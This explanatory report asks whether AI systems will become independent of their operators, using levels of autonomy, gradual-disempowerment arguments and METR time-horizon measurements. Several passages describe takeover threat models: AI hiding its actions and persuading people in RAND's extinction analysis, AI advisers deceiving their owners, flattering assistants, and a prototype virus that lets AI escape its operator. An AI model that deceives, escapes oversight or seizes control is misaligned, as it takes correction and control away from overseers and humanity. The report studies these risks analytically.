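# Whether AI systems will become fully independent of human operators, and what would have to change

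## What it means for AI to be independent of its operators

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now finish long tasks alone and run parts of services that people used to run. People still build, power, repair and pay for these systems, and answer for what they do. Employers, engineers and lawmakers have a stake in whether that dependence will end and what would have to change first. The question also matters a great deal to anyone judging whether AI could cause a catastrophe, because AI systems that still need people cannot outlast them.

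In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American in 2025, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, described a formal analysis of how a hostile AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or greenhouse gases to kill everyone. He and two colleagues concluded that the AI would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions, and the ability to carry on without human support. They judged that the attempt would fail if any of these were missing. The last requirement matters because the AI would have to keep acting to kill every survivor after society had begun to collapse, when nobody might be left to keep the computers running.

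An AI's dependence on human labour is some protection against extinction, but much weaker protection against losing control. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies threats to human survival, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI which had already taken control would be in no hurry and could presumably keep people working until it had replaced them. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026 that she also thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and hold it while still relying on people for key physical tasks.

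In an 1863 letter to the Christchurch *Press*, titled *Darwin Among the Machines*, the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would become the dominant race while people continued to feed, repair and build them. He saw no contradiction in this, since people rule over sheep and cattle but depend on them. If mankind died out, he wrote, the machines would be "as badly off or even worse", at least until they could reproduce unaided. He wanted people to destroy every machine immediately, and argued that if they found this impossible, it proved their servitude had begun. In his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, he wrote that machines had only "the germ of a true reproductive system" but asked whether they might make great progress from there.

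Two mathematicians later focused on machines' speed and intelligence rather than on how they feed and reproduce. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that a machine may act so fast that human criticism comes too late to matter. I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a more intelligent one. He added that people would then need to invent nothing else, provided the machine was docile enough to let them keep it under control.

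### Agents, operators and a data centre

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, using software or machines, without being told what to do at each step. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it, can change or stop it, and is responsible for what it does.

Suppose a wholesaler of building materials uses an AI agent to reorder stock, chase late deliveries and pay invoices. The wholesaler is the operator because it wrote the agent's instructions, can withdraw them, and receives suppliers' complaints when an order goes wrong. But the AI company that trained the underlying model can also withdraw it, and the firm that owns the data centre where the model runs can switch off the machines. An agent that escaped the wholesaler's control would still depend on these two companies to keep running.

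Legal responsibility is hard to assign in such chains. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed hundreds of papers and official documents and found no clear, consistent distinction between a model and a system. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, while a system also includes other components, such as an interface for inputs and outputs. This distinction can determine who is held responsible. In a Chinese case, the developers of the AlienChat application were convicted of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible because they had built the system, and did not blame the maker of the underlying model. By the same reasoning, a court might first consider the responsibility of whoever connected the wholesaler's agent to a bank account.

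### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers distinguish three levels of human control. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action, as when the wholesaler's purchasing manager signs every order. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can step in, as when the manager sees orders go out on a screen and can cancel them. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the actions or watches in order to step in.

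*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives a finer scale with ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless a person vetoes it within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then reports. At level 8 it reports only when someone asks, and at level 9 only when its own program calls for a report. At level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person. Levels 1 to 5 keep a human in the loop, and levels 6 and 7 keep a human on the loop. The human drops out of the loop somewhere between levels 8 and 10, depending at level 8 on whether anyone asks for a report.

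The paper's more useful idea is that designers can automate four parts of a job to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The wholesaler's agent might read every stock record and forecast demand without help, but only suggest an order, which it sends automatically once the manager signs. A single number for the whole arrangement would not show that the manager still decides whether to commit the money.

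*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), by Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, cites a task force of the US Defense Science Board that advised the Pentagon to abandon the debate over how to define levels of autonomy. The task force argued that a mission consists of many functions that change as it proceeds and often run at the same time, each with its own division of labour between person and computer. Splitting a job into four parts answers only some of this objection. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) still uses a scale with five steps, from a machine that assists a person, through a machine under a human supervisor, to "machine only".

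These scales have a larger gap as measures of independence, because they measure who does the work and who makes the choice but not who keeps the machine running. The wholesaler's agent could reach the top of either scale and still stop when the electricity failed.

### Four kinds of independence

Four different things can go by the name of independence, and much of the disagreement about the future of AI comes from mixing them.

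- **Independence in tasks** means finishing a piece of work without human help along the way.
- **Independence in decisions** means acting on choices that no person approves beforehand or can practically reverse.
- **Independence in computing** means staying in operation on computers that no operator provides or controls.
- **Material independence** means needing no human labour for power, chips, buildings, repair or raw materials.

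The wholesaler's agent has a little of the first two and none of the others, as a list of what it needs makes plain.

| What the agent needs | Who supplies it | What would end the need |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | The wholesaler's managers | Goals of its own, which is a separate matter |
| Help with cases it cannot handle | The wholesaler's clerks | Independence in tasks |
| Approval for large orders | The purchasing manager | Independence in decisions |
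| Money to pay for computing | The wholesaler, out of its sales | Independence in computing, by earning the rent or by using computers without permission |
| Computers to run on | The data-centre firm | Independence in computing |
| Electricity | Power-station and grid workers | Material independence |
| Spare parts | Makers of chips and cooling equipment | Material independence |
| Repairs | Technicians in the building | Material independence |

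A system can have one of these without the next. NASA's early Mars rovers had some independence in tasks but very little in decisions. Bradshaw and colleagues recount that the cost of a failure was so high that a sizeable team of engineers directed the rovers closely and left much of their capability unused. The reverse also happens and is more dangerous. If the wholesaler let its agent pay invoices unchecked while the agent still misread one in ten, the agent would have freedom to act beyond its competence, which Bradshaw and colleagues call over-trust. They call the two dimensions "self-sufficiency" and "self-directedness", and insist that neither implies the other. By self-sufficiency they mean a machine's capability to take care of itself in a given situation, which is much more modest than the survival without people that Cotra has in mind.

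NASA designed its Remote Agent software to direct spacecraft with no human in the loop, because signals from Earth would have arrived too late for urgent problems. A probe of that kind may also fly for years without a visit from a technician, but it is not materially independent, because it still needs people to make replacements for parts that wear out.

An AI system can also gain independence in computing alone. In *Import AI 467*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes a research prototype of a computer virus that runs AI models on the machines it breaks into. Such a program would be free of its operator but would still depend on the machines' owners to pay for electricity and replace broken fans.

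It is easy to imagine an AI system that is materially independent but not independent in its decisions, although nobody has built one. Robots could run the mine, the chip factory, the power station and the data centre without human labour, while a human board of directors approved every expansion and kept the power to shut the whole system down. Whether the board could keep enforcing its decisions is a question of control, largely separate from whether the AI needs people to maintain its equipment.

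### Goals of its own

Some definitions of autonomy require more than any of this. bidt's *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, compares several. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 calls a system "autonomous" only if it can change its own goal or intended field of use without outside intervention. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition, written for unmanned vehicles, a human operator or another system assigns the goals. The definition from acatech, the German academy of engineering, also assumes an assigned goal and requires only that the system reach it without human control or detailed programming. The wholesaler's agent might already qualify under the American or German definition, but it falls far short of the international one.

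*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) defines levels of autonomy. At level 1 a system achieves objectives that someone has set, at level 2 it adapts to changes in its environment, and at level 3, the highest, it develops its own objectives. The paper calls an AI fully autonomous when it is at level 3 and no responsible human oversees it.

An AI's goals are better considered separately from its independence, because they affect what it would do with independence, not how much it has. A model in a laboratory might develop aims that nobody gave it and still depend on the staff for all its electricity. An automated mining and manufacturing complex could be completely independent materially, have no goals of its own, and go on carrying out its founders' instructions long after they had died. AI can also be dangerous below level 3. Adewumi and colleagues themselves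 hold that lethal autonomous weapons at level 2, without responsible oversight, are enough to threaten humanity's existence.

### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra sets the most demanding standard in current use, a self-sufficient AI population. She defines this as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power supply and robots behind them, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". Because the copying must continue indefinitely, the standard excludes the space probe and a data centre that runs unattended until its spare parts are gone. It requires all four of this report's kinds of independence at once, as well as growth. Robots would have to maintain the power plants and the buildings. Software improvements might make room for more copies at first, but further growth would require mining quartz, making silicon wafers,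 etching chips and building new data centres. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that AI systems clearly lacked the capabilities for this.

She proposed the standard because she was tired of arguing about "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. She was responding to the writer Dean Ball's claim that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 basically met OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is highly autonomous systems that do better than people at most economically valuable work. Planned Obsolescence disputes the claim but treats arguing about it as a poor use of time. Phrases such as "virtually all" and "cognitive tasks" mean very different things to different readers, so two people can agree that AGI has arrived, or is five years off, and expect quite different worlds. Her standard describes a world in which everyone is dead and the machines keep running, which is harder to misunderstand. It is also directly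 linked to extinction, since AI systems that killed everyone before meeting it would also end themselves.

The point at which AI becomes materially independent is also unclear. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work, a few people still do odd jobs around the system, and nobody can tell how replaceable those people are, because no one can run the test. She also regards self-sufficiency as a late milestone and thinks weaker ones may be more useful to policymakers. In conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, she gave the example of a thousand unskilled workers with head cameras and earpieces, doing whatever physical jobs the AI directs (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, 2026). Lee and Cotra differ by decades on when AI will become self-sufficient, largely because they disagree about robots and chip-making. The AI population in her example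 would fail the test of material independence, even though the workers would decide almost nothing.

Under Cotra's definition, AI systems could be capable of running every part of their own supply chain and still not be self-sufficient, because people had kept control of the power stations and the repair work. If those people died, the AI might not be able to build and deploy robots in time to save the grid. Cotra counts this as an advantage of her definition. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate as soon as the technology allows, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. This forecast depends on what people choose to hand over, so it could be wrong even if every prediction about AI capabilities were right.

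## Why people might hand over control step by step

AI systems could become independent in their decisions without trying to, because people might hand decisions over a few at a time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how this could happen. The title refers to a loss of human influence through many small handovers, without an attack by machines or a sudden leap in what AI can do. Each handover may make sense to the person who makes it, and each AI system may do what its users ask, but the paper argues that the loss could still become permanent and end in human extinction.

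The AI researcher Paul Christiano described an earlier version of this idea in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning will make it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure than goals they cannot. For example, people can learn by trial and error what persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether electing her would help create the society Bob wants. Christiano expected companies to get better at raising profits, and police forces at reducing complaints, until both were doing it largely by deceiving people. He called this "going out with a whimper" and doubted there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

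Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, told a more industrial story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). Companies adopt software that does their managers' jobs, and those that hold back fall behind. The most automated companies, in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, come to trade mainly with one another. Eventually this "production web" needs nothing from anyone outside it, and it uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. Critch also told versions in which engineers lose their jobs before managers and in which banks automate themselves to keep up, both with the same ending. Stopping a single company would achieve little because its competitors would carry on, much as, in Critch's comparison, a group walking to a restaurant keeps going if one person wanders off.

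The ending of Critch's scenario requires AI systems to be materially independent, because robots have to build and repair nearly everything. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a process that can start much earlier, with office work.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, governments and cultures give people a fair amount of what they want. People secure some of this deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But institutions also depend on people as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and audiences, and this dependence may do more than voting to make institutions serve them. People easily overlook this dependence because no society has existed without it.

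Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. People earn money by growing, shipping and brewing coffee, and customers can buy it because they also earn money from work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do the rest. If AI can do nearly all mental work, wages stop being the main way that money reaches people, and companies have less reason to make what people want. The change could begin before the technology is ready. People who expect a profession to disappear will not train for it, which leaves employers with fewer skilled people to hire and another reason to automate.

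Governments have similarly needed educated workers and motivated soldiers, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. A government that lives on oil revenue needs its citizens less. It can buy the loyalty of its army and elite, and has less reason to listen to people it hardly taxes. Taxes on AI profits could put many more governments in that position. AI could also replace soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

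The argument about culture is more speculative. Beliefs have always needed people to hold and spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can write, recommend and repeat ideas without depending on people in this way. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, and people did much of the spreading, so it is weak evidence that human audiences could come to have less influence on culture.

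A loss of influence in one area, such as the economy, can cause a loss in another, such as politics. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income to replace what people had lost, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because people would have to trust the government more just as its reasons to serve them were weakening. Companies that profit from automation could also spend their money on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

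They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the whole process. They expect legal limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a limit costs companies, the more they gain by evading it.

### When a firm drops a human check

All this depends on many separate decisions to stop using a person. A firm keeps a human check if the check prevents more expected loss than it costs. In the wholesaler example, the purchasing manager signs every order. Suppose checking an order takes 2 pounds' worth of the manager's time, a wrong order loses the firm 1,000 pounds, and the manager catches half of the wrong orders.

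Suppose a manager at a wholesaler checks an AI agent's orders and catches half of the errors. Each wrong order costs the wholesaler 1,000 pounds, and each check costs 2 pounds of the manager's time. If the agent gets 1% of orders wrong, checking cuts errors to 0.5% and saves an average of 5 pounds an order, so the wholesaler keeps the check. If a better agent gets only 0.2% wrong, checking cuts errors to 0.1% and saves 1 pound an order, so the wholesaler drops it. The manager is as careful as before, but there are too few errors to justify the cost of the time. The wholesaler breaks even when the agent gets 0.4% of orders wrong.

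Firms rarely bear the whole cost of their mistakes. When cement goes to the wrong site, the builders lose a day's work and their client's house is late. Suppose checking the AI agent's orders costs the wholesaler 2 pounds an order and prevents an average loss of 5 pounds. If the wholesaler bears only 30% of that loss, the check saves it only 1.50 pounds, so it drops the check while the agent still gets 1% of orders wrong. The wholesaler gains 50 pence an order, and everyone else loses 3.50 pounds. The error rate below which the wholesaler saves money by dropping the check has risen from 0.4% to about 1.3%.

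| Errors without the check | Errors with the check | Loss prevented per order | Firm that bears all of the loss | Firm that bears 30% of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 10 pounds | Keeps the check | Keeps the check (worth 3 pounds) |
| 1% | 0.5% | 5 pounds | Keeps the check | Drops the check (worth 1.50 pounds) |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 1 pound | Drops the check | Drops the check (worth 30 pence) |

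In general, the firm keeps the check as long as s × L × (e₀ − e₁) exceeds c, where c is the cost of the check, L is the loss from one error, s is the firm's share of that loss, and e₀ and e₁ are the error rates without and with the check.

Whether a check is worth keeping depends heavily on how much a mistake costs. If a wrong decision cost 1 million pounds, the check that cuts errors from 0.2% to 0.1% would save 1,000 pounds each time, and no sensible firm would drop it to save 2 pounds. So the rule predicts that firms will remove people first from frequent decisions where mistakes cost little, and last from rare decisions where they cost a lot. It also predicts that firms will drop careless checks. People who supervise a reliable system tend to stop looking closely. Even if the agent got 1% of orders wrong, a manager who caught only a tenth of the errors would save the wholesaler 1 pound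 an order, less than the 2 pounds the check costs.

Dropping the manager's check can be the right choice, because at an error rate of 0.2% the check wastes a pound per order. But this calculation treats each order separately, so it leaves out the possibility that one fault spoils 5,000 orders at once, as well as the value of having someone on staff who still knows how to buy cement. And no wholesaler will consider its own tiny effect on whether people keep a say over trade, though losing that say is what worries Kulveit and colleagues most.

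### Whether owners and voters keep control

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic who likes much of the theory points out that wages aren't people's only income. If nobody earned wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are people and could have AI invest the money for them. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between workers that anyone can copy might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. The critic therefore expects economic power to end up with a few people, which would be very bad for everyone else but would leave humans in control.

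The critic makes a similar point about the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies. If AI reliably does what its users intend, these people can ask a truthful assistant whether they are about to lose power, and they have strong reason to act on the answer. The critic guesses that a world where AI is aligned in this sense and everyone still loses control is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

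In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, treats the loss of human control as the default outcome even if developers solve alignment, because people will voluntarily give AI systems more and more power.

There is some historical evidence that owners can lose power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The entrepreneurs were people too, however, so the example supports the critic at least as well. Christiano imagined investors who own shares in ever more profitable companies while their advisers manipulate them into believing that their money is changing the world. That could leave every owner powerless, but only if AI advisers deceived their clients, which would make them misaligned.

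The critic's own attempt at the best case for gradual disempowerment also relies on AI that is somewhat misaligned. In this scenario, about twenty AI companies compete for customers, who prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. People come to think it fine for an AI system to spend some resources on its own aims. Those who want truthful advice use less AI and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. The story is coherent and doesn't require any AI to seek power, but it does require most people to keep choosing bad advice for years when good advice is available.

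Voters are in a weaker position than owners. Shareholders receive profits without working, but a vote is of little use if the government can safely ignore it. Oil wealth does not always lead governments to ignore voters. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Politicians also eagerly court pensioners, who neither work nor fight. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and no country has yet had nearly everyone in the pensioners' position. The theory is much more convincing about ordinary citizens than about humanity as a whole.

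An AI system that served a handful of owners, who could overrule it at any time, would still have operators and so would not be independent in its decisions. But most people would have no more say over it than over a fully independent system.

### Whether people can take decisions back

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also objects to treating every handover as a loss. If AI becomes more competent than people and has better motives, keeping people in charge could be a grave mistake, like letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions. Handing over too much would matter far less if people could take back decisions they were wrong to hand over.

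In the first month, the wholesaler can bring the check back by asking the manager to start signing again. Five years later the manager has left, and nobody else knows the suppliers. Suppose hiring and training a replacement costs 50,000 pounds, and the firm places 10,000 orders a year and wants the money back within a year. This adds 5 pounds an order to the 2 pounds that each check costs. The firm dropped the check when errors fell below 0.4% of orders, but even if it bears all of the loss, it will bring the check back only if errors rise above 1.4%. Between those two figures, the firm goes without a check that it would have kept if the manager had stayed.

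The obstacles could be much greater for a whole society. In one of Critch's stories, people ask their government to shut down the automated companies. The government finds it could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them to survive, a level of dependence that Samuel Butler would have called servitude.

A slow process at least gives people time to react. The critic argues that people will understand the problem much better once it has begun and will have powerful AI to help, so most of the work on it can wait. Christiano expected such reactions to succeed for a while, as people noticed abuses, chose better measures and banned the worst practices. Later, the repairs would become too complicated for people, and AI systems pursuing simple goals of their own would take them over. He also worried that a society good at fixing small failures might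 never have a medium-sized failure that would frighten people into doing more.

The critic is right that gradual change is easier to correct than a sudden takeover. But as the wholesaler's case shows, correcting it depends on someone keeping trained staff and a way of working without the AI, and paying for both during the years when they look like waste. A firm that follows the cost rule will not do this unless a customer, an insurer or a law requires it to.

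### Whether firms that drop people win

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind, perhaps so far that they cannot compete at all. The cost rule supports only part of this. If a wholesaler bears all of its losses and drops the human check at an error rate of 1%, it saves 2 pounds an order but loses an average of 5 to errors, so a more careful competitor can undercut it. Firms can therefore lose business by removing people too early as well as by keeping them too long.

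Firms can easily misjudge when to hand over control, because a system that does well in its developer's tests may do badly in practice. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a sepsis prediction tool that missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. A hospital that had replaced its doctors with the tool would have gained no advantage from being first.

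Competition does reward removing a check early when other people bear the losses, as with the misdirected cement, or when speed matters. If waiting for the manager's signature costs the wholesaler 4 pounds an order in missed discounts, the check costs 6 pounds in all but prevents a loss of only 5 pounds, so the wholesaler drops it even though the agent still gets 1% of orders wrong. As more suppliers use AI to sell, discounts may last for minutes instead of days, and the cost of waiting will rise.

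Competition puts pressure on people who slow the work down or make it more expensive, and shareholders who meet once a year do neither. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that an owner can let AI make as much money as possible with no oversight and still keep the proceeds. So competition explains why managers might lose their role in decisions, but not why owners would lose their companies. Owners who never look at the business would still have the right to overrule the AI, but they would not know when to use it.

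Countries may find it harder to hold back than firms, because no higher government can impose a common rule on them. Christiano expected states that held back to fall behind economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues add that if only some countries hold back, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence. The critic replies that few states lead in AI and few companies build the best systems, which makes agreement easier, and that governments can regulate the companies. Both sides are guessing how strong the pressure will be, and it is probably different in an arms race than in an ordinary market such as cement.

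### How fast organisations change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that better AI will not transform society quickly, because people and organisations change slowly. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years. They accept that AI capabilities will keep improving fast, and they call advanced AI a transformative technology. But they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

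Short timetables for handing control to AI deserve suspicion. A hospital or bank that wants to let AI make decisions has to rewrite its procedures, satisfy its regulator and settle who pays when something goes wrong, and a better model does little to speed up this work.

Many people who work on AI expect much faster change. The philosopher Dan Williams describes their view in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). They think AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and that those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards, perhaps fitting a century of technological progress into a decade. If they are right, the habits of hospitals and banks will not delay the handover of control for long.

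Gradual disempowerment does not depend on which side of this dispute is right. Critch argued that it does not matter how or when banks and governments fall behind the automated companies, as long as they eventually do. If organisations take forty years instead of four to remove people from their decisions, people will have much longer to notice and object, but the incentives will be the same.

Existing organisations may also slow the handover less than they seem likely to, because new ones can replace them. A new wholesaler that uses AI for purchasing from the start has no procedures to rewrite and no manager to persuade. It still has to obey the law and win customers, so the objection that organisations change slowly largely holds in fields with strict rules but is much weaker elsewhere.

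Kapoor and colleagues do not want to keep every obstacle, either. They ask whether drug testing could be faster, and they criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, and some of those reforms would make it easier to hand decisions to AI. Until such reforms happen, handovers are likely to go fastest where nobody outside the firm has to agree. A drug company needs a regulator to accept its trials before it can sell a new medicine, but a wholesaler can stop checking its AI agent's orders at any time.

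## Tests of how long AI can work alone

A firm that stops checking its AI agent's work needs to know how large a job the agent can finish unaided. METR, the organisation where Cotra works, has the best-known measure of this, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR expects a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours to succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

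Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often post METR's chart of these horizons online to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. METR warns against reading the chart that way.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins by timing people on each task. According to its paper *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long.

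An AI agent then attempts every task six times, within limits on time and computing. Software marks the results, and staff review suspicious runs in case the agent cheated. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that gives the chance of success at each task length:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which p is one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). If h is 40 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds half the time on 40-hour tasks and 80% of the time on 10-hour tasks, but it reaches 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes.

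METR publishes the 50% and 80% horizons but no 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. Yet a firm deciding whether to drop a human check needs a horizon for a success rate closer to 99%. The wholesaler in the earlier example kept its check even though its agent got only 1% of orders wrong.

A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI can work unsupervised. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model with an eight-hour horizon also can't necessarily do an experienced employee's daily work. METR's contractors come to each task with little background, so they are more like new hires or freelancers than staff who already know the project.

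A model with a 50% success rate across a set of tasks may reliably complete some and reliably fail others. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The trend and its uncertainty

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, used 170 tasks and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The old tasks gave 165 days for models released since 2023, so part of the apparent acceleration came from changing the tasks.

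Longer time horizons proved harder to measure. In January METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from just under 3 hours to about 12. In February it estimated Opus 4.6's at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 failed too few of the test's tasks for METR to tell where its limit lay. It solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours at least some of the time. In January Cotra had guessed that the leading horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March her guess was over 100 hours. From May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

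METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It had added open-ended tasks and tasks that it expected to take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the update's main results, crediting the news site The Information. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and time horizons keep doubling about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth in a year.

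The working week is a rough figure because most of the human times in the new set are estimates. The same was true of the long tasks in January, when METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Errors in the human times affect the horizons much more than the trend. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person's speed typically differs from another's, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92. METR also leaves out people's failed attempts, and counting them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The analyst could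 not rule out that stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which would affect the trend.

A steady doubling time doesn't necessarily mean steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested METR's assumption that multiplying a task's length by a given factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, the assumption failed between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder than shorter ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The assumption held fairly well above 30 minutes. Today's models have time horizons far longer than that, so the problem affects the early part of METR's chart more than the recent part.

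METR's time horizons may also understate what AI agents can do in some kinds of work. Cotra points to agents that have written a web browser or a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. These jobs would take a person weeks or months, but METR's measured horizon was about 12 hours when agents did them. She attributes this to very precise specifications, which leave little doubt about what the agent must produce.

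### Work that needs judgement

The longest horizons come from tasks that software can grade. In November METR also tried tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models did improve on the design task, where METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

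Training methods probably explain part of this gap. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attempts that succeed. This works well when a computer can check the answer at once, but developers have much less to reward when a choice of research direction takes a year to prove right or wrong. METR has too few such tasks to say how fast models are improving at them, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

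Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tested models on its own staff's work. The tasks included designing graphics and planning research projects, and the models had to gather the background and use the tools themselves. Epoch marked each piece of work against the requirements it would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% meant it could hand the task over to AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the results from October, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 65%.

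Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work. A score of 65% also doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements first. For instance, they came up with promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that anyone could carry out. But AI has already reached the threshold on one task, basic chart-making. Epoch removed it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch's staff now partly automate it.

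The next round, in November, covered six models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

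Results on freelance work are similar, but improving faster. The Remote Labor Index uses real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index first appeared.

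OpenAI reports that its models also do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses company data to argue that projections based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do at work.

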